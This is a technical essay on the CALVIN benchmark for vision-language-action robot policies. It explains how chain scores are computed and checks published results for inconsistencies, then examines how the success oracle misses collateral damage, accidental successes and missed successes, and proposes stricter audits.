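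The preconditions probably explain much of this. Opening the drawer requires only that it is closed, and it makes several other subtasks possible. Lifting a block out of the drawer requires an open drawer with a block in it. Arranging that usually takes two or three earlier instructions, and by then the chain is nearly over. Unstacking requires a stack. Such subtasks are also rare in play data, so a policy may learn them badly, but this may barely lower its chain score because they seldom come up in the chains.

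Because the mix of subtasks is uneven, a policy that handles drawers and switches well but blocks poorly will get tasks it is good at more often in the chains than in the single-subtask evaluation. The eight subtasks that involve only the drawer, the door and the lights make up 24% of CALVIN's 34 subtasks but about 39% of the instructions such a policy receives in the chains.

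## How completed subtasks become an average length

For each chain, the evaluation program records the completed prefix, which is the number of subtasks, from 0 to 5, that the policy completed before its first failure. The average length is the mean of these numbers. Most papers also report the percentages of chains in which the policy completed at least one, two, three, four and five subtasks. These are the prefix rates, written C₁ to C₅, and as fractions they add up to the average length.

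### Why the five rates add up to the average

A chain in which the policy completed three subtasks counts towards C₁, C₂ and C₃ but not towards C₄ or C₅. It therefore contributes to exactly three of the five rates. The same holds for any other result, so if ℓᵢ is the completed prefix of chain i, and [ℓᵢ ≥ k] is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, then

ℓᵢ = [ℓᵢ ≥ 1] + [ℓᵢ ≥ 2] + [ℓᵢ ≥ 3] + [ℓᵢ ≥ 4] + [ℓᵢ ≥ 5].

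Averaging over all chains turns the left side into the average length and each term on the right into a prefix rate:

average length = C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + C₄ + C₅.

Ma and colleagues give this identity in *RoboSeed*, with counts from their own run. They trained a VLA called ABot-M0 on data from all four environments, A to D, and tested it in D, a setting known as ABCD→D.

| Subtasks completed | Chains with at least this many | Chains with exactly this many |
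|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 111 |
| 1 | 889 | 91 |
| 2 | 798 | 77 |
| 3 | 721 | 75 |
| 4 | 646 | 75 |
| 5 | 571 | 571 |

The average length is the sum of the prefix rates, 0.889 + 0.798 + 0.721 + 0.646 + 0.571 = 3.625. The policy finished more than half of the 1,000 chains, and its second most common result was to fail the first instruction. Only 150 chains ended after three or four completed subtasks, even though the average falls between those two numbers.

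### Checking published scores

The identity lets readers check a published score without running the benchmark. With 1,000 chains, each chain changes a success rate by 0.1 percentage points, so rates printed to one decimal place are exact. Their sum should match the printed average except for rounding.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026), which introduces a VLA of the same name, lists 20 CALVIN results for that model and earlier ones in a table. In 18 of them, the rates add up to within 0.01 of the printed average. Both exceptions are results for FLOWER, a smaller VLA. When FLOWER is trained in environments A, B and C and tested in D (ABC→D), its rates are 99.4%, 95.8%, 90.7%, 84.9% and 77.8%. They add up to 4.486, but the table gives an average of 4.53.

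The discrepancy existed before the Xiaomi team copied the numbers. *FLOWER* (2025), the paper that introduced the model, has the same five rates and the same average. Only one of its five CALVIN results for FLOWER passes the check.

| Setting | Pretrained on other robot data | Sum of the five rates | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC→D | No | 4.434 | 4.44 |
| ABC→D | Yes | 4.486 | 4.53 |
| ABCD→D | No | 4.652 | 4.62 |
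| ABCD→D | Yes | 4.736 | 4.67 |
| D→D | Yes | 4.329 | 4.35 |

In the fourth row, C₂ and C₃ are both 96.9%, which would mean that every chain that got past the second instruction also got past the third. Even if C₃ is a typing error, correcting it alone wouldn't close the gap, because C₃ can't be lower than C₄, which is 92.3%. The average would still be at least 4.69.

The rates and the averages may also come from different runs. The FLOWER averages have standard deviations, which suggests several runs, while the rates may come from only one. The identity still holds after averaging over runs, as long as the rates and the average cover the same runs. The table alone doesn't show which number is right.

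Like FLOWER, a model called Tri-VLA has a reported average that doesn't match its rates. *VAMPO* (Ge, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists the average as 4.37, but the rates add up to 4.41. An error of this size matters little when two policies' averages differ by half a subtask, but it can reverse their order when the averages are close.

### What an average implies about a single subtask

A simple model helps to interpret the scale. Suppose a policy completes every subtask with the same probability p, whatever happened before. It then completes at least k subtasks with probability pᵏ, and

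average length = p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵.

The table shows the value of p that gives each of three ABC→D averages from the Xiaomi table.

| Policy | Average length | p | Failures per subtask attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR-1 | 3.06 | 0.84 | 16% |
| MoDE | 4.01 | 0.93 | 7% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.75 | 0.98 | 1.7% |

Increasing the average length from 3.06 to 4.01 roughly halves the failure rate. The increase from 4.01 to 4.75 is smaller on CALVIN's scale but removes about three quarters of the remaining failures.

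The model also shows why a better policy's lead usually grows along the chain. Two policies with p = 0.98 and p = 0.97 are one percentage point apart on C₁ and 4.5 points apart on C₅, even though neither is better at late instructions than at early ones. *StructRL* (2026), which improves a VLA through reinforcement learning, reports that its lead over other training methods widens with chain length and links this to its smoother exploration of actions. Its lead over the closest alternative grows from 0.2 points on C₁ to 1.2 points on C₅. Most of that growth would also appear with constant p, so it is weak evidence of a special strength on long chains.

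### Whether later instructions go worse

Prefix rates can never rise from one position to the next, because a chain that completes four subtasks has also completed the first three. *CounterAlign* (2026) describes their decline as "a natural consequence of error accumulation", but they also decline when p is constant and errors do not accumulate. A better test of error accumulation is the conditional success rate at each position, Cₖ divided by Cₖ₋₁, which is the share of chains reaching instruction k that complete it. If p is constant, this rate is the same at every position.

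| Instruction | ABot-M0 (ABCD→D) | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 (ABC→D) | StructRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 89.8% | 98.3% | 99.3% |
| Third | 90.4% | 97.7% | 97.5% |
| Fourth | 89.6% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Fifth | 88.4% | 95.1% | 94.2% |

The model fits ABot-M0 well. With p = 0.895, it predicts that 895, 800, 716, 641 and 573 chains reach lengths one to five, and every prediction is within six chains of the actual count. It fits the other two policies badly. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 failed none of its 1,000 first instructions but 45 of the 926 fifth instructions it reached, a difference far too large to be chance. A constant p would put its C₅ at about 92%, but the actual figure is 88.1%.

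Later instructions could be harder for several reasons. The mix of subtasks changes along the chain, and the arm starts from its neutral pose only for the first instruction. The policy may have disturbed other objects during earlier subtasks, or may still be following an old plan. *Long-VLA* (2025) describes errors that spread from one subtask to the next, such as a badly placed block that makes the next grasp awkward.

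Difficult chains also tend to end early, which has the opposite effect because the chains that remain are easier on average. Suppose a policy has p = 0.98 in half the chains and 0.80 in the other half. Its conditional success rate would rise from 89% on the first instruction to over 92% on the fifth, even though p stays constant within each chain. The flat rates for ABot-M0 may therefore mean that position makes no difference, or that the two effects cancel out.

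The published rates aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. A researcher could compare success on the same subtask at different positions in the chain, or give the policy the fifth instruction in a freshly prepared scene. The first test requires results for individual chains, which Ma and colleagues say their records don't include.

### What the average hides

The constant-p model fits ABot-M0's chains even though its central assumption, that all subtasks are equally hard, is false for this policy. Ma and colleagues also counted successes by subtask.

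| Subtasks | Successes / attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Push a block left (3 colours) | 133/217 | 61.3% |
| Push a block right (3 colours) | 63/206 | 30.6% |
| Both directions together | 196/423 | 46.3% |
| The other 28 subtasks | 3,429/3,631 | 94.4% |
| All 34 subtasks | 3,625/4,054 | 89.4% |

Sideways pushes account for about 10% of the attempts but 53% of the failures. A policy that succeeded 89.4% of the time on every subtask would get almost the same average length, but its developers would have a different problem to solve. The gap between left and right pushes is also much larger than chance would explain with about 200 attempts in each direction. Ma and colleagues suggest checking whether the training data contains enough rightward pushes, and whether the gripper loses contact while the policy carries out eight planned actions without a new observation. They have not tested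 either explanation.

The denominators are unequal because a chain ends at the first failure. ABot-M0 attempted 4,054 of the 5,000 instructions, failed 429 of those, and never reached the other 946. For a subtask that usually comes late, the success rate therefore covers only chains whose earlier subtasks all succeeded. Another policy would reach that subtask in a different set of chains, so a comparison of two policies on the same subtask may involve different scenes.

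The average also gives more weight to early failures. A policy that fails the fifth instruction loses one subtask, while one that fails the first loses all five, including any it could have completed. ABot-M0 fell 1,375 subtasks short of a perfect score. Its 111 failures on the first instruction were 26% of all its failures but accounted for 555 of the missing subtasks, or 40%.

The policy wouldn't necessarily have completed all of those 555 subtasks. In the chains where it passed the first instruction, it completed 4.08 subtasks on average. If the failed chains were otherwise similar, each failure on the first instruction prevented about four subtasks that the policy would probably have completed. A weakness in a subtask that often comes first, such as "open drawer", can therefore lower the score more than an equal weakness in one that usually comes last.

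### How precise a score is

A different selection of 1,000 chains would give a slightly different average. The prefix rates contain enough information to estimate by how much. The mean of the squared prefixes is

C₁ + 3C₂ + 5C₃ + 7C₄ + 9C₅,

because a chain with three completed subtasks contributes 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, the square of 3. Subtracting the square of the average length gives the variance of the completed prefix. Its square root is the standard deviation, and dividing that by the square root of the number of chains gives the standard error. About 95% of such averages fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value.

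For ABot-M0, the variance is 16.549 − 3.625² = 3.41 and the standard deviation is 1.85. The standard error is 0.058, so the score is 3.625 ± 0.11. The same calculation for Xiaomi-Robotics-0 gives 4.75 ± 0.05. Its margin is smaller because 88% of its chains have the same result, five completed subtasks.

The margin grows when researchers use fewer chains. *CEED-VLA* (2025) reports results from 500 rollouts instead of 1,000, which makes the margin about 1.4 times as wide. If the results were spread as widely as ABot-M0's, the margin would be ±0.16.

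The difference between two policies' scores carries the uncertainty of both. *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions* (2026) tests a policy that receives its tasks as logical formulas. It reports an average length of 3.800, which is 0.114 above a competing method, and a lead of 8.1 percentage points on C₅. If each method ran on 1,000 independently drawn chains, the margin on the difference in average length would be about ±0.15, so the 0.114 lead could be chance. The lead on C₅ is much clearer because its margin would be about ±4.3 points.

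By the identity, C₅ accounts for 0.081 of the 0.114 lead in average length, and the other four rates combined account for 0.033. The two methods are nearly level over the first four instructions and differ mainly at the fifth.

These margins for differences are probably too wide when both policies face the same chains, because chains that are hard for one are often hard for the other. A chain-by-chain comparison would account for this, but it again requires the results for individual chains, which papers rarely report.

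In other respects the margins are too narrow, because they describe only one trained policy. Retraining the same model with different random numbers gives a different policy and a different score. *FLOWER* reports three training runs for each design variant. The standard deviation between runs was 0.04 for the main design, which averaged 4.44, but 0.36 for a variant whose vision-language model stayed fixed during training. A single run of that variant could easily be off by a third of a subtask, several times what the sampling of chains would explain. Many CALVIN results, including those of Ma and colleagues and *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, come from a single training run.

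*Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) averages its CALVIN results over three random seeds. The method changes how a trained model chooses its actions, so the seeds may control only the randomness in that choice. An average "over three seeds" can therefore mean three training runs or three tests of the same policy.

The score also depends on the choice of checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. Ge and colleagues tested several checkpoints from their model's final training stage, found that the score fluctuated, and used the one from step 1,400, which scored highest. Picking the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate performance slightly, and the sampling margin does not correct for that.

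### The ceiling at five and chains of ten

The maximum score is 5, and the best policies are now close to it. *StructRL* reports a score of 4.775, which is 0.026 higher than its closest alternative. That difference amounts to 26 subtasks in 1,000 chains, well within the sampling error. Even a policy with a perfect score could still fail on other chains. A policy that completes each subtask with probability 0.999 would complete all five in 99.5% of chains and score 4.985, and distinguishing it from a policy with probability 0.998 would take many more than 1,000 chains.

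*Long-VLA* introduced L-CALVIN, which extends the sequences from five instructions to ten and so raises the maximum average length to ten. Ge and colleagues used both lengths to compare VAMPO with VPP, the policy it builds on. VPP predicts how the scene will look next and derives its actions from that prediction. Both policies were trained in environments A, B and C and tested in D.

| | VPP | VAMPO |
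|---|---|---|
| Average length, chains of five | 4.28 | 4.56 |
| Average length, chains of ten | 5.53 | 6.73 |
| Share of chains of ten completed | 28% | 39% |
| Contribution of instructions 1–5 in chains of ten | 3.67 | 4.13 |
| Contribution of instructions 6–10 in chains of ten | 1.86 | 2.60 |

VAMPO's lead grows from 0.28 to 1.20 subtasks when the chain lengthens from five subtasks to ten. Ge and colleagues take the larger gains as a sign that predicting the scene accurately matters more in long tasks. The lead would grow somewhat anyway, because a small advantage on each subtask adds up over ten subtasks instead of five.

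However, the first five instructions contribute less to the average in the longer test than in the standard one, by 0.61 subtasks for VPP and 0.43 for VAMPO, so the longer test is not simply the standard one with five more instructions at the end. The constant-p model, fitted to the five-instruction scores, predicts averages of about 7.6 for VPP and 8.5 for VAMPO on chains of ten, well above the actual results. Much of that shortfall is already there by the fifth instruction, so a drop in success later in the chain can't be the whole explanation.

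OpenVLA, an older VLA, completes 67% of first instructions in the ten-instruction results, compared with 91.3% in the standard results that *FLOWER* lists. Chain length cannot explain this gap, because the policy has not yet received the later instructions. Something else must differ, such as the starting scenes, the mix of subtasks or how the model was trained. A score on chains of ten is useful for comparing policies tested on the same chains, but doubling a five-instruction score does not give an equivalent ten-instruction score.

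## Disturbed objects and undone results that the oracle does not count

To pass "open drawer", a robot has to change one number, the distance the drawer has slid out. Describing everything on the desk takes at least 22 numbers: three coordinates and three angles for each of the three blocks, the positions of the drawer and the sliding door, and the states of the two lights. The robot can change any of the other 21 on its way to the handle and still pass. A collateral change is one that the current instruction does not require.

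The other tests are almost as narrow, and no test requires the rest of the scene to stay as it was. The eight tests for the drawer, the door and the lights each depend on a single joint or light. The 26 block tests depend only on the block that moves and what it touches, so a block that never touches it can end up anywhere, including on the floor.

### One chain with three accidents

The table shows four invented runs of the chain "open drawer", "push block in drawer", "pick object from drawer", "stack blocks", "close drawer". The blue and red blocks start on the table, the pink one is in the cabinet behind the door, the drawer is closed and both lights are off. The policy pushes the blue block into the drawer, and the third instruction is to pick that block up again.

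| Run | Collateral change | Results of the five instructions | Completed prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | All pass | 5 |
| 2 | The arm switches on the light bulb while opening the drawer | All pass | 5 |
| 3 | The arm knocks the red block off the desk while pushing the blue one into the drawer | Pass, pass, pass, fail | 3 |
| 4 | The arm knocks over the stack while closing the drawer | All pass | 5 |

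In run 2, the bulb stays on until the end, but no later instruction involves it, so the accident doesn't affect the score. It would have mattered if "turn on light bulb" had come later in the chain. Whether a collateral change affects the score therefore depends partly on which instructions follow. No instruction follows the fifth, so damage during the last subtask never affects the score. Last subtasks make up a sizeable share of a strong policy's results. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 completed roughly 4,750 subtasks, of which 881 came last in their chains.

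Run 3 does lose points, but on the wrong subtask. "Push into drawer" passes because the blue block is in the drawer. Two instructions later, the robot is holding the blue block with nothing in reach to stack it on. It could still put the block down, open the cabinet and stack the blue block on the pink one, but it would have to do all this within twelve seconds. The failure lowers the success rates for "stack blocks" and for the fourth position. A developer reading those numbers might collect more examples of stacking, even though the earlier push caused the failure.

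Run 4 gets full marks although the stack, one of the requested results, has fallen. The oracle checked the stack only once, when the robot let go of it. The robot also undoes two other results, but because later instructions ask it to. It takes out the block for the third instruction after putting it in for the second, and closes the drawer for the fifth after opening it for the first. A check of the final scene would have to distinguish these requested changes from the fallen stack.

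A result can also come undone almost immediately. "Stack blocks" can pass while the upper block is slowly sliding off. The block then lands on the table during the next instruction, whose test does not check the stack.

### The next snapshot includes the damage

The evaluation program takes a new snapshot at the start of each instruction, so anything the robot has already disturbed becomes part of the baseline. If the arm nudges the pink block 4 cm to the right during each of five subtasks, the block ends up 20 cm from where it began, but no single comparison shows it moving more than 4 cm.

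A new baseline can also make a later subtask impossible. Say the policy opens the drawer to 12 cm, which passes, and then accidentally pushes it back to 7 cm while stacking. When "close drawer" arrives, the snapshot shows the drawer 7 cm open. Mees and colleagues' criterion requires at least 10 cm of inward movement, so the policy fails even if it shuts the drawer completely.

A fresh snapshot is the right baseline for judging a new instruction. If the robot accidentally shoved the red block 11 cm to the right and the next instruction was "push red block right", a comparison with the old snapshot would pass that instruction before the robot had moved. The problem is that the standard score doesn't use the earlier snapshots once their subtasks have passed.

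### How often this happens and what it costs

The four runs are derived from the scoring rule, so they don't show how often real policies cause such accidents. Standard CALVIN results don't show this either, because they are only counts of passes. Failure videos would help only partly, because even a complete archive would leave out runs like 2 and 4, in which nothing failed. Ma and colleagues don't have a complete archive for ABot-M0.

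Some evidence comes from *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026), a benchmark that changes the scene, the camera image, the robot or the instruction partway through a CALVIN chain. The main experiments cover ten policies trained in environments A, B and C and tested in D. Each case has three runs with identical actions up to the instruction that the change affects. In one run nothing changes, in another the change is in place when the instruction begins, and in the third it happens while the robot is moving.

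In an exploratory analysis, Pakdamansavoji counted how often a policy completed some other CALVIN subtask during the affected instruction. Depending on the policy, this happened in 3–12% of runs when the change was present from the start and 2–10% when it was introduced mid-motion. If the rate in ordinary runs were 2–12% per instruction and these accidents were independent, 10–47% of completed chains would contain at least one.

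That assumption is very uncertain, because the published rates come from runs with an imposed change, which may itself have caused some of the side effects, and there is no matching figure for undisturbed runs. The count could also be too low, since it covers only changes large enough to complete a subtask. Pakdamansavoji did not analyse the robot's contacts with objects other than the target.

The same experiments better indicate how much a displaced object lowers success on later instructions. In one type of change, the program moved the object named in the instruction, shifting a block by 6 or 12 cm or sliding the drawer or door part of the way along its rail. When the object was moved before the instruction began, success was 7.5 to 16.1 percentage points lower, depending on the policy. These figures understate the effect because the program could make the change in only about half of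 the cases, and the rest count as unaffected. Where something did move, the average drop works out to roughly 24 points, even though the changes were meant to keep the subtask possible.

The effect on the following instruction is smaller. In cases where a policy completed the affected instruction in all three runs, Pakdamansavoji found that it succeeded on the next one 85.5% of the time without a change, 78.0% with a change in place from the start and 77.5% with one that arrived mid-motion. Much of this loss comes from changes to the policy's visual input, such as camera noise, which its own accidents would not cause. Physical changes, such as a moved block or an added obstacle, are probably more like those accidents. They lowered success by 3.0 points when they were there from the start, and by another 2.2 when they arrived mid-motion. The average drop also includes next instructions that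 had nothing to do with the moved object, which may be why it is so much smaller than 24 points.

A few centimetres may matter so much because some policies evidently do better with the blocks in their usual places, and a collateral nudge moves a block away from there. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, an audit of five robot benchmarks, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that CALVIN's standard test in environment D starts the blocks in fixed poses, whereas the training data covers a range. When they drew new starting poses from the training range, the average length fell by 1.03 for a policy called X-VLA, 0.75 for GR-1 and 0.50 for RoboFlamingo. Drawing new instruction chains instead changed it by at most 0.11. However, they moved the blocks before the first instruction, so their result does not measure damage that a robot does along the way.

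Researchers have started to study the wider problem on other benchmarks. Pakdamansavoji cites LIBERO-Safety, a 2026 benchmark for the physical and semantic safety of VLAs, and a 2026 analysis of long household tasks by Rasouli and colleagues, who argue that success rates alone can hide unsafe behaviour and overstate performance.

### A stricter audit

CALVIN's software already contains most of what an audit would need. After each instruction, an evaluation program could run all 34 tests, as the labelling program does, and list every passing test except the requested one. The list would include "turn on light bulb" in run 2, and it would include "unstack blocks" in run 4 if the fallen block wasn't touching another.

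The 34 tests would still miss some of the worst accidents, because none of them passes when a block falls off the desk, tips onto its side or slides straight towards the robot. The audit also needs a limit on how far blocks that aren't part of the task may move or tilt.

The displacement limit has to be larger than the simulator's noise. When checking altered scenes, Pakdamansavoji allowed loose objects to move by up to 5 mm while the robot held still. A limit of 5 cm would be well above that and half the paper's threshold for a push. For a block inside the drawer, the program should measure movement relative to the drawer, or every "close drawer" would count as disturbing its contents. It should also compare each block's position with its position at the start of the chain, allowing for requested moves, to catch the slow drift described above.

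A third check would catch undone results by comparing the simulator with the symbolic state that the chain generator keeps. After "close drawer" in the example, that state should still include "blue block on red block". If the blocks are no longer stacked in the simulator, the robot has undone the stack without being asked. The check would not flag a result that a later instruction reverses, because the symbolic state would change too.

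| Collateral change | All 34 tests | 5 cm limit | Symbolic state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb switched on | Detected | Missed | Detected |
| Uninvolved block moved 12 cm to the right on the table | Detected | Detected | Missed |
| Uninvolved block moved 12 cm towards the robot on the table | Missed | Detected | Missed |
| Block knocked off the desk | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Block moved 4 cm in each of five subtasks | Missed | Detected only against the start of the chain | Missed |

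The thresholds need checking too. Pakdamansavoji reports that a 6 cm move can register as a push, which suggests that the installed configuration used a lower threshold than the paper's 10 cm. An audit based on the 34 tests would then report more side effects than it would under the paper's criteria, so its results should include the configuration file.

Researchers could run these checks after the evaluation if they had saved every action. Restoring a saved simulator state can shift things by up to 1 cm, according to Pakdamansavoji, but replaying the actions from the initial reset is more reliable. In 293 control runs with no change, replay reproduced the original run exactly in 283 and kept the outcome of every instruction in 290. The choice of baseline matters more. An early version of the CALVIN-MAX software failed to update the snapshot for some of the objects it had moved, so pushing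 the arm while it carried a block appeared to lower FLOWER's score by 63 points. With the snapshot corrected, the drop was 1 point.

A simple way to report the result is a clean prefix, the number of subtasks completed before the first failure or collateral change. The four runs completed 5, 5, 3 and 5 subtasks in a row, an average of 4.5. Their clean prefixes are 5, 0, 1 and 4, an average of 2.5. Reporting both averages would show how much of the score came after a collateral change.

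Neither number corrects run 3, where the failure is attributed to the wrong instruction. To correct it, a researcher could replay the chain up to the failed instruction, put the red block back on the table and let the policy continue. If the policy now stacks the blocks, the earlier accident contributed to the failure. This test is the reverse of what Pakdamansavoji did, and it could use much of the same software. If a policy chooses its actions partly at random, one repeat would not be enough, because a second attempt might succeed without the repair. Researchers could use this method on ABot-M0 to find how many of its 429 failures began in an earlier subtask.

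### When disturbance is harmless or necessary

Run 2 gets a clean prefix of zero because of a light bulb, which seems too harsh. Counting every side effect as an error would penalize sensible behaviour. Most people who ask a robot to open a drawer would not mind if a nearby block moved a few centimetres, and if the block is in front of the handle, the robot may have to move it. A policy that never touched anything else might also be slow or give up on cluttered scenes.

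Pakdamansavoji describes a check in which one author judged whether a competent robot could still carry out the instruction in each of 400 altered scenes. The author judged 398 feasible and could not decide about the other two, because CALVIN's instructions don't specify which contact between objects is allowed. In one of these scenes, a block was deep inside the cabinet. In the other, the drawer had partly closed while the robot was carrying a block to it. FLOWER completed the instruction in both scenes.

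This is a good reason to keep the audit separate from the main score and to report different kinds of change separately. An undone result contradicts something the user asked for, and a block on the floor may be out of the robot's reach for the rest of the chain, so both are more serious than a 6 cm nudge. Testing other policies can partly settle whether a nudge was necessary, since one of them may complete the same subtask from the same scene without it.

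The play data could provide a second comparison. CALVIN's recordings include the simulator state for every frame, so the same checks would show how often people moved other objects while opening a drawer or lifting a block. The operators were not told to leave the rest of the scene alone, except that they should not drop objects from the table. They therefore probably disturbed objects more often than the subtasks require. If a policy disturbs objects even more often in similar scenes, the excess would be hard to explain as necessary.

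## Wrong intermediate states, accidental successes and missed successes

Suppose the instruction is "push the blue block to the right". The robot shoves the block 8 cm to the left, bumps its wrist against the cabinet, then pushes the block 19 cm to the right. The block ends up 11 cm to the right of where it started, so the subtask passes, just as it would after one clean push.

The oracle compares only two states, so the wrong turn and the collision don't count against the robot. PyBullet records how hard two bodies press against each other, but the task functions read only which body and which part of it the block or robot is touching. A robot that yanks the drawer open therefore gets the same result as one that eases it open.

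Some of this leniency is sensible. Mees and colleagues value play data partly because it contains clumsy attempts, which can teach a policy to try again, and a test that penalized second attempts would discourage this. Rough handling is harder to excuse, because it could damage a real drawer or gripper. The evaluation code for BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, measures success separately from the robot's time, distance travelled and hand movement, which it compares with human figures. CALVIN's standard score includes no similar measures.

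### Passing at the first qualifying moment

An attempt ends at the first comparison that passes, so the robot doesn't need a secure grip on a block to pass a lift task. In Hugging Face's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, a third-party copy of CALVIN's code, the lift test doesn't limit the block's speed and accepts contact with any part of the robot. A block sliding out of a weak grip can pass, and so can one balanced on top of the fingers.

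A block that has left the hand completely can't pass, because it no longer touches the robot. But one successful comparison is enough to pass, and the benchmark makes thirty per simulated second. A block falls 5 cm in about a tenth of a second, so it can pass, slip and land within a few steps.

Meta-World, another set of simulated manipulation tasks, has a similar rule. According to the Farama Foundation, its multi-task evaluation counts an episode as a success if the success flag is 1 at any point, not just at the end. A brief success has no further consequences in Meta-World because each episode tests only one task, whereas CALVIN starts the next instruction from the moment of success.

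If the next instruction is "place in slider", the robot needs to be holding a block. The program may take the new snapshot as soon as the lift passes, though this is unconfirmed. If so, the snapshot records the slipping block as touching only the robot, which the placing test requires. A moment later the block is on the table, and the policy has been told to put "the grasped object" in the cabinet while the robot is holding nothing.

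The policy can still recover by picking the block up again and putting it in the cabinet, because the placing test doesn't check that the robot held the block throughout. It must be the same block, since the test identifies the object from the snapshot. A policy that learned placing from clips that begin with a block in the hand may instead move to the cabinet and open its empty gripper. The lift would then count as a success and the placement as a failure, although the grip was at fault.

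If the program took the snapshot a few steps later, while the block was in mid-air, the placement could not pass whatever happened next, because the snapshot would show the robot holding nothing.

A robot with a secure grip can also fail the placing test. The lift test checks what the block touches, while the placing test also checks what the robot touches and requires that, in the snapshot, it touch only the block. Suppose the robot lifts a block inside the cabinet and its gripper is against the wall when the block reaches the required 3 cm. The lift passes, but if "place in drawer" comes next, the snapshot shows the robot touching both the block and the desk, and even a flawless placement fails.

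In an evaluation log on Hugging Face, one policy averaged 4.036 over 1,000 chains. The policy failed 60 of its 341 attempts at "place in slider", but only 6 of 175 at lifting the red block from the table and none of 342 at opening the drawer. "Place in slider" made up 8% of its attempts and 17% of its failures. The log doesn't record why attempts failed. Some of the 60 may have started with a slipping block or a hand against the cabinet, but placing a block behind a sliding door is also harder than opening a drawer. The snapshots from those attempts would help to separate these explanations.

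### Letting go is a stricter condition

Stacking and placing tasks count as successful only after the robot has let go of the block, so a policy gets no credit for pressing a held block onto another one.

But the stack still only has to exist for one comparison. A block dropped from 3 cm lands at about 0.8 metres per second, below the limit of 1. If it lands without much spin and touches only the block below, the test can pass on impact, even if the block then slides off. But the physics engine can take several steps for each robot action, and the oracle checks only the state after the last one, so it may miss a very brief contact.

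### Completed requests that score as failures

CALVIN counts a 9 cm push to the left as a failure, although someone who asked for the block to go left might be satisfied with it. The instructions for this subtask, such as "go slide the blue block to the left", don't mention a distance, so the policy can learn how far to push only from the labelled clips. A policy that fails this way didn't reproduce the movement in those clips, but it may still have done what the sentence asks.

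Overshooting is usually harmless, because the attempt ends as soon as the block crosses the threshold.

Other missed successes depend on the state of the scene when the instruction arrives. The cases below are invented, but they follow from the paper's criteria and the Hugging Face copy of the code. In the second row, the drawer is assumed to slide 20 cm at most.

| Instruction | Scene when it arrives | What the robot does | Why it fails |
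|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn on light bulb" | The bulb is already on | Leaves it on | The bulb must be off in the snapshot |
| "Open drawer" | The drawer is 12 cm open | Pulls it out to its full 20 cm | The drawer moves only 8 cm |
| "Pick up the red block" | The red block is on top of the blue one | Picks it up | The block must touch the table in the snapshot |
| "Place in drawer" | The drawer already contains a block | Puts the held block on top of that block | The held block must end up touching the drawer itself |

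When the snapshot doesn't meet the test's starting condition, the robot can't complete the instruction at any point in the full twelve seconds. Switching the bulb off and on again doesn't help, because the program keeps comparing the current state with the original snapshot, in which the bulb was on. The robot can still succeed in the last case by moving the block until it touches the drawer.

The third case, a missed success, comes from the wording of the instruction. The paper lists "pick up the red block" as one instruction for lifting the block from the table, but the wording doesn't mention the table. A robot that takes the block off a stack has followed the instruction as worded and still fails.

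If the drawer can slide out L cm in total and the "open drawer" test requires 10 cm of movement, the test can pass only when the drawer starts less than L − 10 cm open. Neither L nor the threshold in the configuration file has been confirmed, so it is uncertain how far open the drawer must be before the task becomes impossible.

Closing the drawer can also fail by a small margin, because a robot that stops early on one instruction has little room for error on the reverse instruction. For example, if the robot opens the drawer from fully shut, it might let go at 10.3 cm, just after the test passes. When "close drawer" comes later, the robot pushes the drawer back until it is only half a centimetre open. Most people would call that closed, but the drawer has moved 9.8 cm, which is too little to pass.

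In the standard chains, when a request is already satisfied, it is mainly because of the robot's accidents and half-finished movements. Such requests would be more common in a home, since people often ask for a door to be shut without checking whether it is open.

### Telling accidental success from deliberate success

A success is accidental when the movement that caused it was aimed at something else, or at nothing in particular. For example, an arm reaching for the light switch might bump the drawer shut with its elbow. If the instruction was "close drawer", the oracle counts this as a success. There is no record of what a policy was aiming for, so researchers have to judge from its behaviour whether a success was accidental.

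Video is the most direct evidence, because a reviewer can see whether the hand went to the drawer or merely passed it. BEHAVIOR's *Evaluation and Rules* requires entrants to its challenge to submit videos of their runs, and a similar rule would be practical for CALVIN. The policy in the Hugging Face log failed 348 attempts of twelve seconds each, so a reviewer could check them all for missed successes in about 70 minutes. The 4,036 successful attempts would take longer, but a reviewer could watch a random sample.

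Video shows fine contact less clearly, because a finger can hide the point where it touches a block. Contact logs would fill this gap. The simulator already lists the robot's contacts after every step, and CALVIN's code includes a recorder for collecting play data that saves them to a file along with the simulator state. With some adaptation, the recorder could show whether the fingers were on the handle while the drawer moved, or whether the forearm moved it. A log still can't settle every case, because using the forearm can be deliberate, as when people with full hands close drawers with their elbows.

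Repeated runs can show whether a success was luck if researchers move the arm or the target block by a few millimetres each time and let the policy choose its actions afresh. Without such changes, a deterministic policy will probably repeat the same accident. A controlled push should still work after most of these changes, while a lucky bump should often miss. If a bump succeeds only one time in five, the chance of five successes in a row is about 1 in 3,000. However, a policy that always sweeps its arm across the desk might close the drawer every time, so a reliable result can still be accidental. Repeated runs are therefore most useful alongside video.

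Mees and colleagues don't report how often the oracle's result differs from a person's judgment. Such a comparison should give separate error rates for passes and failures, because a good policy has far more passes than failures. If, hypothetically, 2% of the passes in the log were accidental and 10% of the failures were missed successes, there would be about 81 accidental successes and 35 missed ones. Either error also affects the rest of the chain, because the policy attempts the next subtask only if the oracle records a success.

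If a review found four accidental successes in a random sample of 200 passes, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 5%. That estimate would be precise enough to rule out a very unreliable oracle, but not to correct a difference of a few hundredths between two average lengths.

### What better tests would cost

The simplest remedy for momentary successes is to require that they last. A lift could pass only after fifteen good comparisons in a row, which take half a second, rather than after the first. A block in free fall would fail this test, and so would most blocks about to slip out of the hand.

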